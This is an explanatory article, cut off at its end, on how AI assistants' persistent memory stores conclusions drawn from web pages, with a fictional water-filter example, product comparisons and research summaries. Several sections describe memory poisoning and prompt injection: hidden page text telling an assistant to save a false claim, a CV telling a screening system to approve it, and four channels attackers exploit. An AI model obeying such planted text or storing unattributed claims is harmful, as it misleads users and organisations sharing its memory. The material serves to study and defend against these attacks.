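# Persistent memory in language models and how conclusions stored from web pages shape later answers

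## How a language model can remember what it read on the web

An AI assistant's persistent memory is text or records that its software stores outside the language model and adds to the model's input in later conversations. Developers added it so that assistants could remember a user's preferences and projects across conversations. Many of these assistants also search the web, so they can read a page, draw a conclusion from it and store the conclusion. Weeks later, the software can give the model that conclusion without the page it came from. If the page was wrong, or if someone wrote it to mislead AI systems, the error can affect answers to questions that nobody had asked when the assistant read the page.

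Suppose a user asks an assistant which water filter to buy for a kitchen. The assistant searches the web and opens a page with the false claim that the Halden, a fictional filter, has lost its safety certificate. The assistant advises against the Halden and saves the note "Halden lost its certificate" to its memory. The note doesn't record which page the claim came from, or that the assistant found it on only one page. A month later, the same user asks which filter to install in a holiday cottage.

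### What the model has to work with

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that developers do this in big blocks before release and then freeze the weights. Praising the model in a chat does not change them. According to the article, this is good for now, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget some of its training.

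A page published after the developer finished collecting training text is therefore absent from the weights. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's specification page for its most capable model, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026. If the Halden page was published in June, the model could only guess at the filter's status from what it learned about such products in general.

Anything newer has to come in through the context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. That text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, any documents, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and whatever those tools return, such as the text of a web page. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens (a token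 is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

The software sends this whole window to the model again at every turn. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can have the model summarize the text and then replace the original with the summary. Developers call this compaction, and it may drop details. Even within one conversation, a web page can be replaced by a sentence about it.

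Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching documents relevant to a question and adding them to the model's context window before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, connecting a text-generating model to 21 million passages from Wikipedia. A trained encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Questions get embeddings similar to those of the passages likely to answer them. The system then embeds the question and retrieves the passages with the most similar embeddings. An assistant that searches the live web follows the same pattern, starting with a search engine.

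A model that fetches text still uses what it learned in training. On one set of test questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no fetched passage contained the right answer. An answer can combine information from the documents and the model's weights, and a reader cannot always tell from the wording which part came from which.

### The memory store and the two-line scheme

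An assistant with only weights and an input window would lose access to the Halden page when the user closed the conversation. But the software can keep records between conversations in a memory store. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the model writes it down. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message, without any change to the model's weights.

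Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the mechanism into two lines:

M' = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U', R(U', M'))

M is the memory store at the start of a session. U is the session's input, which consists of the user's question and any accompanying documents. Pulipaka and colleagues mean documents that the user attaches or links, but for an assistant that searches on its own, U also includes the pages it fetches. W is the memory writer, the component that decides what to store. It takes the input and the existing store and produces new records, or none. The sign ∪ adds these to the old records, and M' is the resulting store.

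U' is the input to a later session. R retrieves the records from M' that seem relevant to U', often by the same kind of similarity search that finds documents. G is the language model, which generates the answer y from U' and the retrieved records. In the Halden case, W produces the note about the certificate, U' is the question about the cottage, R returns the note because both concern water filters, and y is a recommendation that omits the Halden.

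The page is part of U and does not appear in the formula for y, so unless the assistant searches again, G has nothing to check the note against. The process can fail at any of three steps. W may store nothing, R may not retrieve the note, or the note may not affect G's output. Pulipaka and colleagues count an attack as successful end to end only if the planted memory is stored, retrieved and used. They also measure each step separately, because failures to store and failures to recall need different explanations.

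Real systems differ from the scheme in some ways. W can be the answering model, which calls a memory tool, or a separate program that monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Some products insert all their notes at the start of every conversation, in which case R returns the whole store. Taken literally, the scheme also keeps the Halden note forever, because a union only adds records. Many systems instead run a background process, called consolidation, that merges, rewrites or removes records.

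### Three places where a web claim can sit

| Place | How long the claim lasts | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Current input | Until the conversation ends, or until compaction drops it | The user, by starting a new conversation; the developer, by clearing the search result |
| Memory store | Until a person or a background process deletes or rewrites the record | The company or person running the assistant; the user, where the product gives access to the record |
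| Weights, after training on the page | Until further training changes them or a new model replaces the old one | The developer of the model |

Lewis and colleagues tested whether they could update a model's answers by replacing the text it searches. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy was 12% or lower. Replacing the text had updated the answers without any training, whereas a model without a searchable index needs further training to change what is stored in its weights.

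A memory store made of text has the same advantage, since people can read and edit it. Unlike the Wikipedia index, though, it may hold only the system's conclusions about documents and not the documents themselves. If the owner of the Halden page corrects it, the next web search can fetch the corrected version, but the stored note will not change.

Researchers have recently proposed moving material from the input or the store into the model's weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a trade-press article, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method on October 27, 2026 that gives a model a scheduled offline phase. During this phase, the model takes no input, and the method transfers what the model picked up during use into its long-term weights. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) starts with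 retrieved documents. One copy of the model makes predictions after reading the documents, and an add-on memory learns to shift the predictions of a second copy, which doesn't have the documents, toward those of the first. The system can then reuse the information without fetching anything.

Both are research methods, and the article on Google's work discusses a product only as a possibility. In a product built this way, a false conclusion about the Halden could be stored as slight adjustments to many numbers, with no line of text to delete. The add-on design makes such an error somewhat easier to remove, because training changes only the add-on. A developer could presumably discard the add-on and keep the main model, but would also lose everything else the add-on had learned.

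### False claims and planted instructions

The Halden page, as described so far, contains only a false statement. A different page might also contain text, perhaps hidden from human readers, telling the AI system to save something to memory. That would be prompt injection, which is text in a document that the model obeys as an instruction even though the user did not write it.

Text that a language model reads can act as an instruction because the model has no internal boundary between commands and data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where software can enforce such a boundary. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, where one applicant has hidden a sentence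 in the CV telling the system to approve it. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and recommends limiting what a system can do after an attack succeeds.

A model that ignored every instruction in web pages would still take in a false claim, such as the one about the Halden's certificate, because its user asked it to read those pages for facts.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that models often adopt wrong answers even when they can recognize them as wrong. In more than ten million trials, they gave twelve models proposed answers as evidence, many of them wrong. In their introductory example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. In separate trials, they asked the models to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly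 rejected when asked to judge them. On science problems, the figure reached 99.4%.

Their formula for what happens is

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) · exp φ(y)

Here q(y) is the probability that the model gave to an answer y before it saw the evidence e, and p(y | e) is the probability afterwards. φ(y) is the push that the evidence gives to the answer it proposes, and it is zero for every other answer. The exponent 1 + a is the weight that the model's earlier view keeps. A reasoner who followed the rules of probability would have an exponent of 1. Kawada and Kellis measured exponents between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic tasks. At 0.4, a model that had favoured the right answer over the proposed one by ten to one would favour it by only about two and a half to one, before adding the push from the evidence. The exponent was lower when the proposed value came from a tool than when a user stated it, which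 is a concern for an assistant that receives web pages as tool results.

The models in the study were given problems with checkable answers, not product pages, so extending the result from a wrong sum to a false claim about a water filter is an extrapolation. It seems a fair one, because those models could have checked the answers and mostly failed to, while a model cannot work out a certificate's status for itself.

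The difference between claims and instructions matters most for defence. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a classification of attacks on agents' memories, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) separate explicit commands to store something from fabricated facts that a page presents as ordinary knowledge. A filter can look for a command's wording, although David C warns that an attacker can rephrase it endlessly. Fabricated facts are harder to filter because they look like the rest of the page.

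An attack can also combine instructions with false claims. Pulipaka and colleagues planted instructions in documents to get a false memory stored, and the memory's later effect depended on the model treating it as true. By then it makes little difference how the memory was written, because a page with a hidden command and a page with a false statement can leave the same four words about the Halden.

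### Memories about the user and conclusions about the world

Dash and colleagues describe factual memory as knowledge about the user or about the environment. For example, "The user is allergic to nuts" is about the user, while "Halden lost its certificate" is a conclusion about the world. Software may keep both in one list, in the same format, but users are more likely to notice errors about themselves. They can usually tell when a statement about their own allergies is false, but few know anything about the certification of water filters. A developer could block a good deal of planted text by having the assistant store personal facts only when the user has typed them. No similar rule works for conclusions about the world, because an assistant that searches is supposed to get those from other people's pages.

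The distinction also affects how far experimental results carry over. Pulipaka and colleagues tested fabricated memories about the user, such as a taste for a certain brand of drink or a standing wish about where to send files. Assistants have memory largely to keep such details, so a planted preference matches what the memory writer is meant to save. Results on planted preferences don't show whether a bare claim about a product's certificate would be stored less often, because it fits that purpose less well, or more often, because it doesn't have to be presented as something the user said.

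Some records belong to both groups. After the kitchen conversation, the assistant might store "The user ruled out the Halden because it lost its certificate". This accurately reports the user's decision, and the user would confirm it if asked. But it also carries the false claim that the Halden lost its certificate into the next conversation, and a memory writer that accepted only facts about the user would still store it.

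## What deployed assistants store and who shares it

A stored note about the Halden might affect one user's answers or a whole company's, depending on the product. The companies that make these products explain memory mostly to people worried about privacy, so they go into detail about chats, emails and personal facts and write much less about web pages.

The table compares ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft's assistant for office work) and OpenClaw, an open framework for running a personal AI agent. An agent is a model that works through a task using tools such as a browser. Claude has two rows, one for Anthropic's apps with built-in memory and one for Managed Agents, a service developers use to build their own agents. The entries draw mainly on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *Using agent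 memory*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, help pages from Microsoft, and OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, mostly as they stood in late 2026.

| Product | Who writes, and when | From what | In what form | On by default? | Can web text get in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A background process; in the older version, ChatGPT during a chat | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | A summary that the process keeps updating; in the older version, a list | OpenAI doesn't say for personal accounts; off in regulated workspaces | OpenAI doesn't say |
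| Claude apps | Claude, during a chat or task | Chats, tasks and requests to remember something | Short files, one per topic | Yes for individuals; varies for businesses | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Claude Managed Agents | The agent, during a session; optionally a separate job between sessions | Whatever the agent handles; transcripts of past sessions | Text files in a folder | A developer has to attach a store, which is then writable by default | Yes, as Anthropic warns |
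| Gemini | Gemini, from saved chats; Google doesn't say when | Saved chats, the user's instructions, and some connected Google apps for users who opt in | Insights, with a summary that the user can edit | Yes at the UK launch | Google's wording allows it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot, during a chat | Conversations, requests to remember something, chat history | A list of saved memories | Yes, under an administrator's control | Unclear |
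| OpenClaw | The agent, during work; a background process on a schedule | Notes and transcripts, including text from the web | Plain text files with a database index | Yes | Yes, with a label |

### ChatGPT's move to background memory

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the current system, describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, saved memories, launched in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date. For example, a note about the Singapore trip would stay the same after the trip ended.

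In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which reads the chat history and builds memories from many conversations, so users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember something. This version ran alongside the saved list, and OpenAI says it was never sufficient as a memory system by itself.

The June 2026 version is a new system built on dreaming. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other countries and to free users over the following weeks. Including free users became practical because serving them now takes roughly a fifth of the computing power it did before. Some users can still switch back to the older list.

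A false claim about a water filter would have been less likely to enter the 2024 system unless the user asked ChatGPT to remember it. Since 2025, the user hasn't had to do anything, because a process the user can't see selects from the chat history, which includes the conversation about the kitchen.

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. As OpenAI describes them, these criteria cover how well ChatGPT uses its memories to serve the user, but not whether a remembered claim about a product was true when it was stored.

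### Claude's topic files and agent stores

Until August 2026, Claude summarized conversations after they ended and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now writes short topic files during conversations, so a deadline mentioned in one is available in the next.

The same update gave chat and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, a single memory. The sharing applies when Cowork runs in the cloud rather than on the user's computer. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, was not part of the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, Anthropic had recently added Cowork to its Chrome extension, and conversations in the browser's side panel are now part of a user's history. An agent that works in a browser probably reads many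 more pages than a person would ask about in chat.

Anthropic has also begun turning memory on by default for some business customers. In August, each member of a Team or Enterprise organization had to turn it on themselves. It now starts on for members of most organizations created on or after October 31, 2026, unless they had turned it off before. The organization's owner can still disable it for everyone.

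Anthropic limits what Claude may save by subject. By default, Claude stores nothing about matters such as health, religion or politics, and it never stores government ID numbers, even if the user asks. These rules protect sensitive facts about users. They wouldn't stop the Halden note from being saved, because a water filter's certification is not a sensitive subject.

In Managed Agents, by contrast, a memory store is a collection of text documents, which the agent sees as a folder and edits with ordinary file tools. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session, and Anthropic now allows 10,000 memories in each. The agent can write to a store by default, but the developer can make it read-only.

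Developers can reorganize these stores with a job that Anthropic calls a dream. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the job reads one store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganized copy to a new store. The original stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Developers can also let dreaming update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's May announcement of the feature, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). OpenAI uses nearly the same name for a process that its users do not start and cannot inspect in this way.

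### Gemini and Copilot

Gemini refers to the chats in a user's activity log and generates what Google calls personalised insights from them. Users can also write entries themselves, such as a standing request for vegetarian recipes, an example given in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

When Google brought memory of past chats to Britain, it said in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* that the setting was on by default. But the October 2026 privacy notice lists Memory among the features for which Google relies on a user's consent under EU or UK law. It is unclear from these two statements whether memory is on by default for new British users today.

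Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that its consumer assistant's memory notes a user's interactions to build up a profile. Two months later, alliparrett (2025) introduced memory for Microsoft 365 Copilot on the company's community site, with examples such as a preference for Python in data science. Copilot shows a notice when it saves something, and it later merges related entries and updates outdated ones. According to Microsoft, the administrator setting that allows memory is on by default, and users don't need a paid Copilot licence.

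Copilot, like ChatGPT, started with individual notes and has since begun to draw on whole past conversations. A Microsoft notice to administrators scheduled the general release of this feature to begin in mid-September 2026 and finish by late October.

### Whether text from the web can enter memory

A claim from a web page can enter memory directly, when the memory writer reads the page. It can also enter indirectly, if the assistant repeats the claim in its reply, the software saves the conversation, and a later process reads the conversation and stores the claim. A company that keeps every web page away from its memory writer could therefore still store claims from those pages.

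According to its developers, OpenClaw stores text derived from web pages and records an origin for every entry in its memory index. The origin can be the owner, the agent, the system, or "untrusted", which covers web pages, tool output, and other people in a group chat. Untrusted text can be stored in the daily notes, where the agent can find it by searching. The software does not promote it to the small set of long-term files or insert it into a conversation automatically.

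In OpenClaw, once a tool returns something from the web, every message the agent writes until the user's next message also counts as untrusted. This protects against the saved-chat route, though perhaps only for one turn. If the agent reports that the Halden has lost its certificate and the user replies, "So which one should I buy?", the agent may repeat the claim without searching again. As OpenClaw states the rule, that second answer would apparently count as the agent's own work. OpenClaw itself acknowledges a different gap, that the rule covers only tools that declare their results as coming from the network. Reading a local file doesn't trigger it, so a saved copy of the Halden page would presumably not be marked as untrusted.

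Web content can also enter the memory of Managed Agents. Anthropic warns developers about agents that handle untrusted input, including fetched web pages. A prompt injection in a page could get such an agent to save harmful text, which the agent would trust in later sessions because it came from memory. Anthropic recommends read-only access for reference material and for any store that the agent does not need to change. The warning concerns planted instructions, but an agent with write access could also save a false claim from a page with no injection, and read-only access would prevent that too.

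Google comes close to saying that facts from web pages can enter Gemini's memory, but never says so outright. If the Keep activity setting is on, the saved activity includes "info from websites that you visit with Gemini", and Google uses this activity to personalise the user's experience, depending on settings and region. For Gemini in Chrome, the full page content is stored in the user's account only temporarily and does not appear in the activity log. Only some information about the page and whatever Gemini wrote about it in the chat are kept longer.

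Google confirms that outside material can persist through saved chats. To make Gemini forget something from a connected app such as Gmail, Google tells users to disconnect the app and delete the relevant chats, because Gemini might still use information from a past chat. These instructions cover a user's own apps, but a sentence taken from a web page would be in the same kind of chat.

OpenAI doesn't say whether web text can enter ChatGPT's memory. Its list of sources omits web pages but includes past chats, which often contain claims from the web. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks what to buy for underwater photography, and ChatGPT says which flash trigger works with which flash, with a link to a retailer's website. Once ChatGPT saves that conversation, the retailer's claim is part of the history that dreaming processes. OpenAI doesn't say whether dreaming processes ChatGPT's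 replies or only the user's messages, or whether it treats web claims differently from personal details.

The list also includes content from connected apps such as Gmail. Anyone can email a user, so ChatGPT's documented inputs include text by strangers, whether or not they also include web pages.

Anthropic also doesn't describe how it safeguards and evaluates memory in the Claude apps, though it says it does both. Its warning to developers shows that the company knows about the problem, but not what the apps do about it. Microsoft mentions conversations, requests and chat history in its descriptions of Copilot, which leaves open the same question as with ChatGPT.

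Claims from web pages may enter an assistant's memory even if the product's documentation doesn't mention them. The documented inputs include whole conversations, and a conversation in which the assistant searched the web will usually contain claims from the pages it found. The companies publish no figures on how often a memory writer picks out such claims, so experiments would have to measure it.

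### From one project to one user

The narrowest range for sharing memory is a single project, which in these apps is a group of related chats. ChatGPT's project-only setting lets chats in a project refer to one another but blocks references in either direction between them and chats outside the project.

Claude's projects are more open. New memories from a project go into that project's own memory, but if the user has memory turned on, Claude can also use them in chats outside any project, though not in other projects. A Halden note saved in a project called "Kitchen" could therefore affect an ordinary chat about the cottage, but not one in a separate "Cottage" project. The user can prevent this by turning off "Use account memory" on the project's page. Under Claude's older memory system, each project was separate.

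Outside projects, an assistant can normally use a stored conclusion in all of one user's conversations, and Claude can also use it in Cowork tasks. Temporary chats are the main exception. In ChatGPT, they can use existing memories if the user allows it, but they never create new ones. Microsoft says Copilot's temporary chats neither use nor create memories. A user can therefore research a product in a temporary chat without the assistant storing a conclusion.

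Memories can also move to another company's assistant. Google's *Make the switch* describes how a user copies a prompt into another assistant, gets a summary of their preferences, and pastes it into Gemini, which saves the details. Claude has a similar import feature. The summary might well include "ruled out the Halden because it lost its certificate". Gemini would then receive a web claim as text pasted in by the user, without the page or the conversation it came from.

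### Stores shared across an organization

In the Claude apps, each employee's memories are separate even in a company account, and the account's owner can't read or edit them. But developers can build agents that share a store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organization-wide store that agents can only read, alongside a store for each user that they can also write to. In that setup, a bad conclusion from one session stays with one user unless somebody copies it to the shared store.

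If the shared store is writable, every session attached to it can read what any other session wrote. A company might run a dozen purchasing agents on such a store. One opens the Halden page and notes the lost certificate, and from then on all twelve leave the filter out of their recommendations, though eleven never saw the page. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its security guidance that shared memory is the quickest way for one affected session to contaminate all the others. It advises developers to divide memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, depending on the work.

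Dreaming can spread a conclusion further. Anthropic advertises that dreaming finds patterns no single agent could detect and shares lessons among agents. It can take up to 100 transcripts as input, so a conclusion that appeared in only one could end up in a store that many later sessions use.

Developers have a good reason to accept some of this risk. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reports that its agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors after they began to learn from every session. This is a customer's figure from a product announcement, which includes no description of how Rakuten measured it. Agents get this benefit by reusing earlier conclusions, so a developer who stops all reuse loses it.

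### Cached answers

A stored conclusion can also reach other users if the software keeps an answer cache, which stores finished answers with the questions that produced them. When someone else asks the same question, or one with a sufficiently similar embedding, the software returns the old answer without running the model again. Developers do this to save time and money.

An answer cache stores whole answers, so it doesn't need a memory writer. If the first user's answer left out the Halden because of the false page, everyone whose question matches, including people who have turned memory off, gets the same answer until the entry expires. It makes sense to keep personalized answers out of such a cache, but a developer would want to reuse the answer to a general question like "Which water filters have a valid safety certificate?"

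The memory pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't describe an answer cache, so it is unclear from them whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini reuses answers between users. Prompt caching, which developers also use to save money, reuses the model's intermediate calculations for a stretch of input it has already processed, but the model still generates a new answer each time.

### Chats used for training

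Stored information can reach the most people through training, which can affect everyone who uses a later model. For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces. Google uses saved activity to train generative models when "Keep activity" is on. That activity includes information from websites that people visit with Gemini, so Google may train on web material. Google doesn't train on temporary chats.

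A single false claim probably would not survive this process, because one conversation is a tiny part of a training set. Neither company explains in these documents how it selects or filters chats. Human reviewers at Google also check a subset of chats, mark inaccurate answers and suggest better ones, but a reviewer would have to look up the certificate to catch the Halden error. The claim would be more likely to survive if it appeared in thousands of chats, which could happen if many people asked about water filters and their assistants all found the same page.

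## Turning a retrieved page into a stored conclusion

A claim from a web page usually goes through several rewrites before it enters the memory store, from which it can reach another conversation or another user. Each rewrite can drop something a later reader would need, such as the page's address, its date, the words "according to", or the model's uncertainty about the claim.

### Five wordings of one claim

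Suppose the Halden page is a review-site article dated June 12, 2026, that says, "According to an installer we spoke to, the Halden has lost its safety certificate." The table gives an invented example of how the wording might change as a model stores the claim in memory.

| Step | Wording afterwards | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| The software converts the page to text | "According to an installer we spoke to, the Halden has lost its safety certificate." | The date, which stood in a banner above the article |
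| The model answers the user | "I'd avoid the Halden. A review site reports that it has lost its safety certificate, but I couldn't confirm this." | The installer, who was the site's only source |
| The memory writer selects what to keep | "A site reports that the Halden has lost its certificate." | The model's doubt |
| The memory writer compresses the wording | "Halden lost its certificate" | The words "a site reports" |
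| Consolidation merges the note with another | "User only buys certified water filters, so not the Halden" | A separate claim that someone could check |

A web page is code that a browser turns into a layout. Before passing the page to a model, software extracts the main text and may discard a date or footnote outside that text. The search tool usually returns the page's address in a separate field, so the address is lost if any later program doesn't copy that field.

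The model then writes an answer from this text and whatever else it found. A careful answer can add useful information, such as the note in the table that the model couldn't confirm the claim. But a memory writer that reads only the answer receives no information about the installer.

A model often selects and compresses in a single step, by reading the conversation and listing the facts worth keeping. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, used a prompt modelled on Mem0, a widely used memory system. The prompt requires concise facts that "should make sense without the original context", which is sensible because the later model may see only the note. Both "Halden lost its certificate" and a longer note naming the site and the date would meet this requirement.

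### Four ways into the store

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to store something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Any incoming text that seems to fit a rule in the developer's prompt, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement |
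| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarizing prompt and the model |
| Learning a procedure | Something about a finished task, such as recovery from an error | The agent's judgement that the steps are reusable |

The plain false claim about the Halden could enter through the standing policy, because it is relevant to the user's question about water filters. It could also enter through compaction. A planted instruction in the page would enter through the explicit channel. And if the agent saved its method for choosing filters as a procedure, that procedure might include a step that leaves out the Halden.

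Dash and colleagues also list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model. It has no boundary between instructions and data, and it can't reliably attribute a passage to its source when several sources share its context window. Another two are in the prompts developers write. Rules about what to save are often vague, and summarizing prompts typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

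The remaining five are in the surrounding software:

- Nothing checks a record between the decision to store it and the storage itself.
- The user's words, web pages, tool results and old memories all share one window.
- Text from outside can help fill that window and so bring on compaction.
- Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it.
- An agent that refines its own procedures treats every run without an error as confirmation, so a bad step can become more firmly established with use.

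For the Halden claim, the vague rule and the model's uncertainty about sources would be enough.

### Errors in what the memory writer selects

Memory writers also store false statements when nobody is attacking them. Chen, Niu and colleagues (*HaluMem*, 2025) generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, with about 15,000 labelled facts for a memory system to store or update. They ran six memory systems on the conversations and examined the stores after each session. One of the six, Zep, has no function for listing what it extracted from a session, so they could test it only on updates and questions.

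In the standard version of the test, none of the other five systems scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it stored. Four of them stored fewer than half of the facts they should have. When a fact changed, five of the six systems missed the update more than half the time, mainly because they had never stored the old fact.

One part of the test comes close to the Halden case. The assistant mentions a false detail in passing, and the user neither confirms nor denies it. Chen and colleagues measured the share of these details that each system ignored:

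false memory resistance = details ignored / all false details

The scores ranged from 45% to 81%, so the systems stored between 19% and 55% of the false details. Memobase, which scored best, stored only about 15% of the true facts, so it avoided false memories largely by storing very little. The false details were about the users' own lives, and users can check such details more easily than a filter's certificate.

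Newer systems do better on some of these measures, according to their developers' own tests. *MemReader*, from April 2026, missed only 5% of updates in the standard version of the test, but *TRUSTMEM*, from June, still missed 49%. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, from July, reports a system that found 91% of the facts in a longer version, with irrelevant dialogue between the useful parts. Its resistance to false memories was still lower than that of the best earlier systems. Finding more of the true facts doesn't by itself stop a system from storing false ones, and may even lead it to store more of them.

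### Losing the source and the doubt

A stored statement can also mislead when it matches what the memory writer read but no longer shows who made the claim. Zhan, Guo and colleagues tested this in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), using 350 pairs of conversation histories based on customer-service tasks. Each pair contains two histories that a memory writer should treat differently. In one, the user states something directly. In the other, the same statement comes only from another source, such as an outside report, a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it.

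Seven models each wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some of the statements as if they came from a more authoritative source than they did. In the remaining combination, the model stored no statements from sources other than the user.

| What happened to statements the user had not made | Average share |
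|---|---|
| The model did not store them | 74.0% |
| It stored them with the limits of their source | 8.2% |
| It stored them without those limits | 17.8% |

About two thirds of the statements that reached memory had lost the information that should have restricted their use. A low error rate across all statements could hide this. GPT-5.5 stored only 11.2% of the statements and lost the limits on 5.2%, so nearly half of those it stored had lost their limits.

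Better instructions helped the models keep the limits on a statement. When Zhan and colleagues marked the statement and told the models to keep it, the models stored 83.5% of the statements and dropped the limits from 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced that to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as many statements. A developer could easily add such an instruction, but in a real conversation nobody marks the important statement beforehand.

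In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested whether doubt is lost when Mem0 and another product, LangMem, rewrite conversations into separate facts. Kwon gave them a casual remark that a colleague called Alice had been promoted to administrator, phrased in five ways. Both products turned it into a flat statement every time, while a comparison store that kept each message word for word never did. Kwon also tried four different models for extracting facts in Mem0, and each removed the doubt in at least four of the five phrasings. The rewriting step therefore seems to be the main cause, more than any one product or model.

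In a smaller test on Zep, which stores dated facts in a graph, the result depended on the kind of doubt. Across twelve invented people, Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it stored "rumor has it" claims that way for eleven of them. It dropped the name of whoever made the claim for all twelve, although it also kept the original message. This is a problem for web research, where most doubt is expressed as attribution, such as "a site reports".

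Kwon then told the extracting model to keep the user's own degree of certainty. The model still captured the fact in all five phrasings, and an agent that later read the memories granted access wrongly in 10% of cases, down from 45%. These are small, constructed tests on remarks in chat, and Zhan and colleagues also worked from customer-service conversations. Neither study shows how often a claim from a web page loses its source. But they show that memory writers can drop the source and the doubt without any attacker, and that a builder can reduce the loss by telling the model to keep both.

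### Choices for a builder

A builder first has to decide whether the answering model writes its own memories through a tool or a separate program writes them. The answering model has the page in its context window, so it can record the page's address and that it found the claim on only one site. But the same window may contain planted instructions, and the model has to decide what to store while also working on the user's task.

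A developer can test and replace a separate program independently of the assistant, and can keep the text of web pages away from it. The program doesn't need a large model. In *MemReader* (2026), a version with only 0.6 billion weights had the highest accuracy for extracted memories on the HaluMem test. However, the program may receive only the assistant's account of a page, so it can't store a doubt that the assistant didn't mention.

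The next choice is whether to store raw transcripts, extracted facts or free-form summaries. Yuan and colleagues compared all three on 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, using only GPT-5-mini. With the best of three recall methods, the model answered 81.1% of the questions correctly from raw pieces of transcript, 77.3% from extracted facts and 73.3% from a summary of each session. Storing the raw text required no model calls, while the other two required at least one per session.

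The recall method mattered more than the form of storage, and Yuan and colleagues warn that raw text may lose its lead when the context window has little room. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) also found that word-for-word text did better than extraction, even though each extracted record included a quotation, the speaker's role and a confidence score.

The strongest argument for storing web claims as raw text is that an attribution such as "according to an installer" stays with the claim. But a raw transcript that includes the page also preserves any instruction planted there, and few users would read through it to find an error. Extracted facts are easier to inspect and correct one at a time. Summaries take up little space and can keep the order of events, but they mix claims from different sources in one paragraph.

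A builder can combine these forms. *MemFit* (2026) uses summaries only to find the relevant stretch of conversation, and the model then answers from the original messages. Jin, Wang and colleagues store raw evidence, search cues and factual claims as separate types of record, and their system treats a claim as fact only if evidence supports it (*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, 2026).

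A memory that the assistant writes immediately is available in the next conversation, and the assistant writes it with the page still in view. Writing memories later, in the background, takes less computation, and *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a system that updates its memory only once every few sessions for that reason. A background writer can also take later corrections into account. In Kwon's tests, when a session mentioned Alice's promotion and later her loss of administrator rights, both products stored the correction. Similarly, if the assistant found the certificate register ten minutes after reading the Halden page, a program that read the whole conversation could store the right answer.

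### Merging records

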